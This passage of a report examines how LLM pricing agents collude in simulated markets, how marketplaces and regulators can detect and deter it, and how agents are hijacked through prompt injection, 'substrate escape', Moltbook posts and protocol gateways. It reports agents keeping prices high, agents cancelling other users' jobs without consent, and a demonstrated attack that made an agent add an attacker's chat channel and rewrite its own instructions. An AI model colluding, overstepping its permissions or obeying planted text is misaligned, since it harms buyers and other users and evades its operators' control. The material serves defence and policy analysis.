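Sceptics object that these markets are small and unusually stable. They have two or four sellers with fixed costs, and nobody new can enter. In the real marketplace, the cost of wood pulp changes, buyers negotiate, and a new mill can join whenever prices look attractive. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities. Lee reviews theory and experiments with people, both of which suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

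Some of these doubts have answers. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand, and when they gave one firm a better product. Lee found strong collusion with four firms, and the German petrol stations operated in a real market with changing costs. But all this evidence comes from markets with a few sellers who can watch each other's prices. None of it shows what would happen among forty mills, or among strangers on the open web who may never compete with each other again.

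The results also depend on instructions. One added remark lowered the price in the GPT-4 experiment, and a different set-up nearly eliminated the markup in the study by Bichler and colleagues. Because few companies publish their prompts, simulations cannot show how often real selling agents collude. None of the instructions that led to high prices asked for them, so a mill could raise prices with a harmless-looking prompt and never find out. Asking the model is no safeguard either, since when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion, the answer was no.

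There is a deeper disagreement about whether the high prices are collusion at all. Lee cites research on simpler learning programs which found that prices can stay high merely because the programs have not tried enough low prices to discover that undercutting is profitable. The price-war test by Fish and colleagues counts against this explanation for language models, because notes about a rival's likely reaction changed the price. But the punishment they measured was weak, and Gemini ignored most undercuts, which supports the explanation. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that language models can keep prices high than of how they do it.

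According to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software on its own initiative does not break competition law in most jurisdictions, because authorities look for communication between competitors. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason. The wider definition of collusion, which includes harm to those whom the rules protect, requires coordination but not a message between the agents, so somebody still has to show that each agent's price depends on what the other does.

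Similar prices can have other causes. If pulp becomes more expensive, every mill will charge more. If all the mills use the same model and read the same market report, their agents may choose the same price without reacting to each other. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an example from outside pricing. Groups of nine agents read the same record and chose where to send their requests. A group could complete up to eight jobs if its members spread out, but groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 on average because agents with the same information were making the same choice. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

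Even a difference in pricing speed can raise prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay found that online sellers who updated prices daily charged about 10% more for the same products than the seller with the fastest software, and those who updated weekly charged about 30% more. They analyse such markets as competition between sellers with unequal technology.

The petrol study can rule out some of these explanations. Margins already subtract the cost of fuel, and a common shock would also have affected stations without rivals. For language models, Lee's mixed markets show that sellers do not need identical models to keep prices high. But collusion was lower among four different models, so similarity may still help sellers collude.

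### Bad results without collusion

Groups of agents can also do badly because they coordinate too little. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when several people share a resource and each has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios around a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each, they compared a single agent serving everyone with separate agents that could exchange messages. The table gives average results for two of the five models.

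| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | Value of changes merged in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

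The causes varied. In the computing scenarios, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list. Clear instructions to book a same-day visit and rules on following up raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the single agent.

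In the group orders, one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team of agents did. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the reruns succeeded with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% without it.

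None of this is collusion, even though the agents had different principals and the group suffered, because the agents did not coordinate to benefit themselves at somebody else's expense. Their own users bore the losses, and better communication was the remedy in the group orders. If two mills were fixing prices, better communication between them would make things worse for the publisher. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) likewise studies agents that decide separately whether to use a limited resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. They can overload the resource without coordinating.

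Some of the behaviour was hostile but not collusive. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to a language model that judged consent. Opus 5 agents never did. An agent that does this alone is breaking the rules, but two researchers' agents would be colluding if they agreed to cancel a third researcher's jobs and divide the freed budget between them, even if the group as a whole finished more valuable work.

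## How each model detects and deters collusion

Authentication does not prevent collusion. Two paper mills' selling agents may both have genuine keys, valid tokens and permission to set prices, and still collude to keep the price of paper high. Authentication is useful mainly afterwards, for identifying which company to punish.

Detection and deterrence therefore depend on who can observe several agents at once, and who has the power and the motive to act.

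| Question | Single organisation | Broker | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the messages? | The organisation | The broker, unless the agents encrypt them or talk elsewhere | Only the agents that exchange them |
| Who sees the outcomes? | The organisation, for its own agents | The broker, for the whole marketplace | Anyone, for payments on a public ledger; often nobody, for the rest |
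| Who can punish? | The organisation | The broker, by suspending or fining members | Courts and regulators, if they can identify the companies |
| Who wants to? | The organisation, if it is the victim | The broker, if high prices drive buyers away | Mostly the buyers, who have little power to do so |

### How a penalty changes the calculation

Each mill earns £1,500 a week when both collude, £2,200 when it undercuts the other and £1,000 when both compete, so collusion holds if the discount factor δ is at least 7/12, or about 0.58.

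Now suppose that each colluding mill has a 2% chance each week of a £15,000 fine. This costs it £300 a week on average, or 3 in the units of the example. The collusive profit falls from 15 to 12, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (22 − 12) / (22 − 10) = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

Mills with a discount factor of 0.7 could have sustained the high price before, but not with this penalty. If the fine doubles to £30,000, the expected penalty is 6 and a colluding mill earns only 9 a week, so it would do better by competing, however patient it is. In general, collusion brings no gain once the expected penalty reaches the difference between the collusive and competitive profits, which is 5 here. *Institutional AI* uses the same condition to design its sanctions.

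The calculation assumes that the mills know the chance of a fine and care only about average profit. It also assumes that a mill stops paying the penalty as soon as it undercuts, and that nobody fines honest mills. If the mill still pays the penalty in the week it undercuts, its profit that week falls to 19 and the threshold is 7/9, or about 0.78. If mistaken fines instead cost competing mills 1 a week, their weekly profit falls to 9 and the threshold is 10/13, or about 0.77. Fining honest mills therefore weakens deterrence, because honest behaviour no longer protects a mill from fines.

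How the penalty varies with the price also matters. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a stable cartel settles on, while fixed fines alone leave it unchanged. A mill that would pay £15,000 for any overcharge has little reason to keep the overcharge small.

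### When one organisation has all the logs

An organisation has a clear reason to look for collusion when it is the victim. If the publisher's purchasing and approval agents habitually split large orders to stay under the approval limit, the publisher can detect this by adding up its orders to each supplier. If the limit were £500, five orders of £450 to one mill in a week would stand out.

The publisher can also make such habits less likely. It can use separation of duties, giving the two agents different instructions, memories and human managers. It can also require structured messages, with fixed fields instead of free text, which leave less room to discuss strategy. But Reid and colleagues point out that agents can signal through the size or timing of a bid. The pence in a price can carry any of 100 signals, so the publisher might have its agents deal in whole pounds. The publisher also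 needs to monitor everything the agents produce, including code and files.

Reid and colleagues also suggest a honeypot evaluation. Testers tell an agent in one run that it is unmonitored and in another that it is monitored, and keep everything else the same. A difference in behaviour is a warning sign, but finding none proves little because the agent may have recognised both runs as tests.

The logs may include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined how useful this reasoning is by having nine models set prices in simulated markets. It compared the influences on prices that each model described with those that statistical tests found, and each model's stated intentions with how it priced against its rivals.

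Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most. With two sellers, it captured 98% of the possible gain from collusion, and its reasoning openly described cooperation. GPT-5 captured 56%, and its reasoning was the most accurate about what influenced its prices. An auditor who looked only for misleading reasoning would have had little reason to examine GPT-5.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring reasoning cannot be the only safeguard and that someone must also audit prices. Their results support this but do not show that reading the reasoning is useless. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have recognised coordination from the Claude models' reasoning, and they did not measure how often a monitor looking for it would succeed. Developers could also make this evidence less reliable. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents to avoid openly collusive messages may teach them to coordinate in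 less visible ways.

Full logs do not help if the organisation gains from the collusion. Suppose a wholesaler runs two selling agents under different brand names, and both send quotes to the publisher, which thinks it is comparing rivals. The wholesaler can see the coordination in its logs but profits from it, and no outsider can read the logs. A compliance team that reports to the sales director would face pressure to ignore the scheme. Buyers would need an independent auditor with access to the logs, or an employee willing to report the scheme.

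### What a marketplace can detect

A marketplace can compare sellers that cannot see each other's logs. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring for synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce each other, and supply that rises and falls together across supposedly independent sellers. For instance, the marketplace could test whether two mills' prices follow each other more closely than changes in the cost of wood pulp can explain.

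Even a good test would produce many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose the marketplace tests 1,000 pairs of sellers, of which 10 collude. The test catches 90% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones:

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 colluding pairs flagged
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 honest pairs flagged

The test flags about 59 pairs, of which only 9, or 15%, are guilty. Suspending them all would punish about 50 honest pairs. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 8 guilty pairs and 2 or 3 honest ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. They may not be, because a shared cost that the marketplace has overlooked could make honest sellers fail both.

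A flag is therefore a better reason to ask for logs than to expel a seller. The marketplace can also use circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop trading when a measurement passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which a marketplace automatically suspends sellers with matching price rises. Suspension stops the harm quickly, but it can leave a remaining seller with no competition, as would happen if only three mills sold a grade of paper and the marketplace suspended two.

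Delaying retaliation is a gentler option, since slow reactions make collusion harder. If mills had to wait three weeks before matching a rival's price cut, the threshold would rise to about 0.84, slightly more than with the expected penalty of 3. The drawback is that honest mills would also have to wait before offering buyers a lower price.

A marketplace that earns a commission may have little financial reason to detect or deter collusion unless the collusion drives away enough buyers to reduce its income. Suppose it takes 5% of sales, and collusion raises the price of paper from £900 to £1,000 a tonne. If weekly sales fall from 100 tonnes to 95, its commission rises from £4,500 to £4,750. If they fall to 85 tonnes, it drops to £4,250. A marketplace that also sells its own paper gains from high prices on those sales too.

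Members can reduce this conflict by writing the checks into the marketplace's terms and having an outside auditor run them. Reid and colleagues argue that the shared agreement must also require members to monitor their own agents, because few will volunteer to look for collusion that makes them money.

### Do enforced rules work?

*Institutional AI* tests automatic enforcement in a simulated market modelled on Lin and colleagues' experiment, where two firms run by language models could collude by each specialising in one of two goods. The researchers ran the market 90 times each with no rules, with a ban on collusion written into the agents' instructions, and with enforced rules.

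The enforced rules were set out in a governance graph, a public file listing the statuses a firm can have and the events that change its status. A firm could go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. An ordinary program, with no language model, compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds. Firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

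Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforced rules. The ban raised GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale of 0 to 4. Most enforcement was mild, with 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

These results probably overstate how much collusion the rules removed. The program that imposed the fines looked for specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers scored collusion by the same two features. The agents moved away from the pattern that brought fines, but they may have colluded in another way that the score missed. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real effect on the market, although the fines account for some of the drop.

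The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to stay just inside the thresholds. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding from participants the conditions that trigger circuit breakers protecting shared resources. But if a marketplace's owner also sells paper, hiding the thresholds would prevent the mills from checking whether the owner applied the same ones to itself. The owner could publish the rules and penalties and show the exact thresholds only to an outside auditor.

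Garra compared three remedies in the market designed by Fish and colleagues, with two pricing agents that both used DeepSeek-V3.1. The first warned the agents in their instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from their profits, based on the chance of detection and each firm's accumulated overcharge. The last added a third seller that set random prices around the original competitive level.

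The table shows results for the instructions that led to the highest prices in the original study. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

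Garra recalculated the competitive price for the market with a third seller, so the negative index there means that the two agents priced below the new, lower level. The damages worked although nobody had told the agents about them. The agents saw only lower profits, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator.

Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from a single model and seven runs per remedy. The simulated regulator also had the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which is an unrealistic advantage. A marketplace would have to estimate them, and it would fine honest mills if its estimate of the competitive price were too low.

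The warning more than halved the index here, while the written ban in *Institutional AI* made almost no difference. The models, markets and wording all differed, so it is hard to say why the results did too. Such instructions are very easy to add, but a marketplace has no good reason to rely on them alone.

### More sellers, or more varied ones

A marketplace can also try to make collusion harder to sustain. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to test several ways in which sellers might differ. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to do so over a short period.

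| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
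| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data between sellers weakened collusion, as repeated-game theory predicts. For example, a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a price cut. A marketplace can decide what data its members receive, but not how patient they are. Giving one mill less data than another would be unfair, so the marketplace might hide rivals' prices from all mills. This would be hard to enforce because a mill could pose as a buyer and ask for quotes.

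Adding a third seller raised prices in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues but lowered them in Garra's, possibly because the added sellers behaved differently. Garra's third seller set its prices at random and so could not collude, whereas Keppo's was another patient profit-maximiser. A marketplace that admits one more mill therefore cannot count on lower prices, though five sellers brought prices close to the competitive level.

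Requiring sellers to use different language models looks even less dependable. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger tended to lead on price and the smaller to follow, which kept prices almost as high as with identical models. In *Institutional AI*, pairs of models from different companies divided the market about as much as identical pairs did, although Lee's market with four different models was less collusive. Pairing a language model with the simpler learning program made a bigger difference, apparently because the program did not respond to the language model's price signals, but few sellers would accept a rule that dictated their pricing method.

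### Public records and hidden owners

In the decentralised model, outsiders usually cannot read the sellers' messages, but they can see some of the outcomes. If sellers take payment through a blockchain, anyone can collect the amounts and dates and look for prices that move together. But the payments do not necessarily show what the buyer received, so a high price may reflect better paper rather than collusion. Colluding sellers can also use the records to find out who gave a secret discount and punish that seller sooner.

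Sybil identities make the records harder to interpret and, as Reid and colleagues note, can help a party evade rules on competition. The effect shows up in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds the squares of all sellers' market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly. If twelve independent sellers of recycled paper have equal sales, the index is

12 × (1/12)² ≈ 0.08

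If one party secretly owns nine of them, it has 75% of sales, and the true index is

(9/12)² + 3 × (1/12)² ≈ 0.58

The first figure suggests healthy competition, while the second shows a market that one seller dominates. The publisher could ask three sellers for quotes and receive all three from the same party. Hidden ownership would also defeat any rule that relies on a minimum number of sellers.

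Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, can make collusion more stable because they can enforce unlawful promises as well as lawful ones. Reid and colleagues list smart contracts among the ways for agents to make enforceable promises, and Zhu and colleagues note that they can encode commitments, payment conditions and dispute procedures.

The two mills could each deposit £800 in a smart contract that pays the money to the other mill if the depositor cuts its price. Undercutting would then earn £2,200 − £800 = £1,400 in the first week, less than the £1,500 from keeping the price high. Collusion would therefore hold even if the mills cared nothing about future profits. Any deposit above £700 has this effect, so two strangers who expect to meet only once could still fix a price.

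The contract works only if it can observe the prices, for instance because the sales take place on the same blockchain. A mill could still secretly refund a buyer by another route. A public contract may also be evidence of the scheme, since anyone who finds it may be able to read its terms. However, it identifies the parties by their keys instead of their company names.

Even if someone uncovers the scheme, no one can suspend the sellers from the whole network, and a seller that buyers avoid can return under another identity. Reid and colleagues suggest that colluding agents could also shape the reputation records and customs that new agents treat as normal. A newcomer might then copy the high price without knowing how it arose. Nobody has yet observed this at scale.

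### What competition law prohibits

The law generally prohibits coordination between businesses, not high prices in themselves. The UK's Competition Act 1998 covers agreements and "concerted practices", a wider category that includes some informal coordination. Some pricing programs react predictably to rivals and punish price cuts. According to *AI and collusion* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, the prohibition applies to such programs only to the extent that the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. The law firm Linklaters likewise writes in *Agentic AI* that purely parallel conduct, or tacit collusion, is not itself unlawful. Two mills whose agents independently learn to match prices may therefore have broken no rule.

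The CMA may also be able to use a market investigation to remedy harmful coordination without establishing whether the businesses had a common understanding, so it would not have to prove what a mill, or its agent, intended. But such investigations lead to changes in the market rather than fines for past conduct, so they add little to the expected penalty that mills face.

Other cases are much clearer. In 2016, the CMA held two online poster sellers responsible for agreeing not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace, even though they had used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

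Rivals can also break the law by sharing confidential information through a common intermediary, an arrangement known as hub-and-spoke collusion. The paper marketplace could be such a hub if it offered the mills a pricing tool that drew on all their confidential quotes. The CMA warns that a pricing provider can be liable if it bases recommendations to rivals on confidential information from each. Conventus Law reports that in March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into whether three hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a data analytics company. In the United States, Keppo and colleagues say the Justice Department's case against RealPage targets information-sharing that makes coordination possible.

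European Union law takes a similar approach. The legal article *Algorithmic Collusion* explains that Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers coordination through direct or indirect contact between companies, as well as express agreements. Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* cites the *Eturas* case, which confirmed that companies can breach Article 101 by colluding through a shared computer system, even without an explicit agreement. A company could avoid responsibility by publicly distancing itself or reporting the matter. By this reasoning, a mill would be unwise simply to ignore a marketplace message suggesting a limit on discounts.

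If the CMA proves a breach, it can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover, and individuals can face fines, disqualification as directors or criminal conviction. It also offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Rewards and leniency make detection more likely when somebody knows about the scheme, but they help less if the agents developed it themselves and no employee has noticed. The CMA also screens markets for signs of algorithmic collusion and suggests businesses test how their agents respond to differently worded prompts.

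Specialists disagree about whether the law needs to change. The Competition Law Association's panel notes, *When Codes Collude*, record the view that AI complicates the analysis but leaves the economics of tacit collusion unchanged, so there is no strong reason for wholesale reform. Emanuele Tarantino, the European Commission's chief competition economist, is more concerned, saying in MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says* that agents that collude on their own initiative require "serious reflections" from enforcers. The case against reform is strongest when rivals share software or confidential data, because existing law covers such contact. It is weaker for agents that learn to keep prices high from public information alone, since their principals may never have been in contact or known that prices were too high.

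## What happens when agents cross from one model to another

A company picks its controls to suit the deployment model it thinks it is using. The actual model can change without the company deciding to change it, because outsiders partly determine what its agents read and whom they deal with.

### Changes that nobody decided on

The publisher's customer-service agent answers questions about orders and grants small refunds. The publisher built it for readers typing into a chat window and tested it on people. If a reader's personal agent types instead, the deployment model changes even though the software stays the same. Reid and colleagues would place a known customer who has agreed to the publisher's terms in their federated tier, and an anonymous visitor in an open environment. The same chat window can therefore serve both.

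The publisher cannot reliably tell which customers are agents. It could offer agents a separate interface, but Reid and colleagues point out that nothing forces an agent to declare itself, so an agent can use the interface meant for people. Puzzles designed to keep bots out have drawbacks, and capable agents increasingly solve them.

Tests with people can miss problems that agents cause, partly because an agent can repeat a request far more times than a person would. Suppose the customer-service agent grants 1% of unjustified refund requests. If each attempt is independent, a person who tries three times has about a 3% chance of success, while a personal agent that rewords the request 200 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A limit on requests per account would fix this particular problem, but the publisher would have had little reason to set one for human customers.

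The change is harder to notice when an agent only reads. The publisher's market-research agent summarises posts on a paper-trade forum and passes the summaries to the purchasing agent. Both agents are internal, so the system looks like a single-organisation deployment, but a stranger can influence them without contacting them by posting text written for agents rather than people. The publisher can look for such cases by listing whose text reaches each agent's model and where each agent can send data.

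### Substrate escape

An agent can also leave the model its operator intended. Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate escape" for cases where an outsider induces an agent to act through a channel, protocol or service that its operator does not govern. For example, a mill's selling agent might ask the publisher's purchasing agent to continue a negotiation on the mill's own chat server. The marketplace could no longer check or log the messages, but the publisher would still think it was buying through a broker.

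Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a 2026 demonstration of this. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat services. An employee had connected it to a company's chat and document systems, and the researchers planted instructions in an ordinary-looking business document. When the agent processed the document, it added a chat channel that the researchers controlled and began following instructions sent through it. This channel was invisible to the company's own systems. The researchers then changed the agent's standing instructions so that they could still influence it if the channel was removed.

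The attack needed no software flaw, because adding chat channels is a normal function of OpenClaw, so an approval list that covered only tools might have missed it. The operator also has to restrict who can change the agent's settings, and should not let the agent change them itself. Reid and colleagues recommend letting an agent connect only to listed services and treating any link from a counterparty as content to read, not as a command to follow.

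A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible but not how often it works. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, lists changing an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations, which suggests that the demonstration was not an isolated case. Zenity Labs also maintains that a different model would not materially change the outcome. A later public challenge counts against this claim. About 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent and failed to make it reveal a secret (Willison, 2026). The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to run commands or change its own files because of an email. The challenge tested one agent and one goal, so it does not show that the agent would have resisted every attempt to add a channel.

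OpenClaw's developers have since closed some routes. According to The Hacker News (2026), a later version moved contact names and location labels out of the main prompt and marked them as untrusted. This does not help against what the security company Varonis calls agent phishing, where a believable request arrives through a normal channel. For example, an email from a supposed colleague asking the agent to move a conversation elsewhere may contain nothing hidden for a filter to find.

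### Counting injection attempts on Moltbook

The best-known figure for text aimed at agents comes from Moltbook, a social platform where one person could register any number of agents. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam, covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January 2026. It reports that 506 of the posts (2.6%) contained instructions meant to manipulate the agents reading them. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all copies of the same text, which asked agents to upvote a post and follow certain accounts.

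The count has several limits:

- The sample included about 45% of the posts then on the platform but only about 1% of the comments.
- Riegler and Gautam explain how they measured the tone of posts, but not how they identified the 506. Other researchers can use the published data but cannot repeat the count exactly.
- They call the manipulation techniques effective, but did not measure whether any agent obeyed.
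- The worst accounts did not become hostile by themselves. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that somebody had instructed them to behave that way.

Other counts differ widely. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 13,799 injections among 137,014 items from Moltbook, about 10%. Keane gives a rate of 18.85% for an earlier sample and attributes the difference largely to one prolific agent, but the totals reported for that sample (4,209 injections among 47,735 items) give a rate of 8.8%. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category than prompt injection. It also found that harmful posts often appeared in ordinary discussions of how to run agents, so an operator could not avoid them by keeping its agent to sensible topics.

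These figures show that an agent reading a public site is likely to encounter text designed to control it. The publisher cannot tell from the figures alone how likely its market-research agent is to be hijacked, because that depends on the model, the harness and what the agent is allowed to do.

### How instructions spread between organisations

A planted instruction can include a request that the agent pass it on to other agents. Reid and colleagues cite Lee and Tiwari, who named this "prompt infection". It works because "one bot's output becomes another bot's input", as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* puts it.

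Suppose a post on the paper-trade forum tells agents to recommend a certain wholesaler and to repeat this instruction in anything they write. The market-research agent copies the instruction into its summary. The purchasing agent reads the summary and includes the instruction in requests for quotes to several mills. One mill's selling agent then repeats it to the mill's suppliers, so the instruction is now influencing companies that have never visited the forum.

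Whether it keeps spreading depends on two numbers. Let *n* be the number of other agents that each affected agent writes to, and *q* the chance that a recipient obeys the note and passes it on. Each affected agent then affects, on average,

*R* = *nq*

others. If *n* is 20 and *q* is 10%, *R* is 2 and the number of newly affected agents doubles at each step. After five steps, one agent has led to 62 more. If better filters cut *q* to 4%, *R* falls to 0.8 and the spread dies out after reaching about five agents on average, including the first. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores agents that receive the note twice. It does show that filters can stop an outbreak without catching every message, provided that most organisations use them.

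Each organisation sees only a small anomaly. The publisher's logs contain an odd recommendation, and the mill's contain a strangely worded request for a quote. Neither would justify an investigation, and neither company can see the other's logs. An agent's memory can also separate cause and effect in time. Fortune (2026) reports a warning from the security company Palo Alto that an agent may store harmless-looking fragments and only later assemble them into instructions. By then, the message that brought the first fragment may be weeks old.

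Reid and colleagues suggest taint tracing, in which software tags each piece of text with its origin and carries the tag through every later step. If the market-research agent summarises twenty posts, its summary must keep the tag "public forum", and the purchasing agent's harness can block tagged text from triggering a payment. The drawback is that most of what the publisher's agents read may soon carry such a tag. The tag also helps the mill only if it stays attached when text passes between companies, which requires a common format and some reason to believe the sender.

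As another precaution, an agent that cannot take actions can paraphrase outside text before other agents read it. This can disrupt instructions that depend on exact wording, though a faithful paraphrase may preserve their meaning.

A broker can see messages from more companies than any one member can. The marketplace's operator could notice the same odd sentence in messages from ten companies and warn them all, unless the members encrypt their messages end to end. An infected agent might also reword the note each time, which would defeat a search for exact copies. On the open web, nobody sees traffic across companies by default, so companies depend on one another to report incidents.

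So far, there is better evidence that attacks are attempted than that they spread between agents. The repeated posts in Riegler and Gautam's data came from one account repeating itself, not from agents infecting one another. Reid and colleagues describe a compromise moving through several organisations, but as a scenario rather than a recorded case.

### Gateways between protocols

Organisations that use different protocols may connect through a protocol gateway, a program that translates messages from one protocol to another. Suppose the publisher's internal agents use A2A with company tokens, while the unknown seller of recycled paper uses ANP. The seller signs its quote with the key for its DID. The gateway checks the signature, rewrites the quote as an A2A message and attaches a token that the publisher's agents accept.

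A careless gateway loses a lot of security information in this step. The original signature does not match the rewritten message, so the approval agent has to rely on the gateway's assurance that the message is genuine. If the token identifies the seller only as "external partner", the publisher can't tell sellers apart or apply a limit to each one. Restrictions on what the seller may ask for, or on passing the task to others, may have no equivalent in the new format. The token may also remain valid after the seller revokes a stolen key. Token exchange through a broker carries similar risks, but when the protocol also changes, the two sides may not have matching fields.

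King and colleagues would require such a gateway to authenticate the parties on both sides, preserve the record of who asked for the task and who passed it on, and log how it translated each request. Anbiaee and colleagues warn of three problems when systems combine protocols with different trust assumptions. The same name or field can cause confusion if it means different things on each side. In relay abuse, an attacker passes a genuine message to a recipient or setting that its sender did not intend. In a downgrade, an attacker steers the exchange towards the weakest method the gateway accepts.

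Suppose the publisher's gateway accepts orders and quotes in three ways: signed ANP messages, A2A messages with an API key, and plain email. If the attacker's cost of abusing each route is *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, and all three lead to the same internal token, the cost of attacking the publisher is

*c* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃)

Stealing a well-protected signing key might cost £50,000, obtaining a leaked API key £500, and writing an email almost nothing. Better protection for the signing key would then add no security, because an attacker would use one of the cheaper routes. The publisher has to close the weaker routes or give them less authority, for instance by accepting price lists by email but not changes to a bank account. It must also prevent the gateway from switching to email automatically when a signature check fails, because an attacker could make the check fail and then send an email.

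### A minimal mapping

Anbiaee and colleagues propose that any layer between protocols should carry across at least identity, capability and provenance, all tied to the protocol context so that nobody can reuse them elsewhere. They do not specify a format or test the idea, but a purchase shows how it could work. An editor asks the purchasing agent for £180 of recycled paper from the unknown seller.

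| Field | Outgoing order | Incoming quote | Risk if the gateway drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The publisher's DID, with a reference that the publisher can trace to the editor and the agent | The seller's DID, with the result of the signature check | All outside sellers look alike |
| Capability | One purchase, for at most £180 | May quote a price for this order | A quote passes for a command |
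| Provenance | A fingerprint of the editor's request | "Outside text, received through ANP", with a link to the stored original | A stranger's text looks like a colleague's |

The order moves through the gateway in five steps:

1. The purchasing agent sends the gateway its request, with a token that names both the editor and the agent.
2. The gateway checks the token and the spending limit, then writes an ANP order with the three outgoing fields and signs it with the publisher's key. The seller does not learn the editor's name.
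3. The seller returns a signed quote. The gateway verifies it, stores the original and writes the three incoming fields.
4. The gateway signs these fields together with the order number, the protocol, the intended recipient and an expiry time. If someone attaches them to another order, the check fails.
5. The purchasing agent's harness checks the fields before the model reads the quote.

Suppose the quote also contains a link to an MCP server for calculating freight. The harness blocks the connection because the capability field allows the seller only to quote a price. When the purchasing agent asks for approval, the provenance field shows the approval agent that the price came from an unverified outsider and not from the publisher's own records.

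The gateway becomes a trust root. Anyone who controls it can write false fields, and internal agents will accept them. An auditor can discover this later from the stored originals, provided that the gateway cannot delete them. The mapping also can't strengthen a weak protocol. If a seller arrives through a protocol that never verified its identity, the gateway should record the identity as "unverified" rather than vouch for it.

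### Narrow scope or shared standards?

The remaining options are to limit what an agent may do or to admit only counterparties that meet shared standards, which are the two ways of dealing with unfamiliar counterparties that Reid and colleagues describe.

The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a useful guide to narrowing: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks this attack. The market-research agent must read untrusted posts, so the publisher can deny it access to contracts and let it send only fixed fields, such as a product, a price and a date, to the purchasing agent. The customer-service agent needs both customer records and untrusted messages, but it can reply only in the chat and open only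 the record of the customer who logged in.

Narrowing an agent makes it less flexible. If the customer-service agent gets 1,000 enquiries a day and its fixed procedures cover 800, staff must handle the other 200. At six minutes each, that takes 20 staff hours a day. A narrow agent can still make mistakes within its limits, such as granting a refund it should have refused. The publisher also has to test whether several harmless tools become dangerous in combination.

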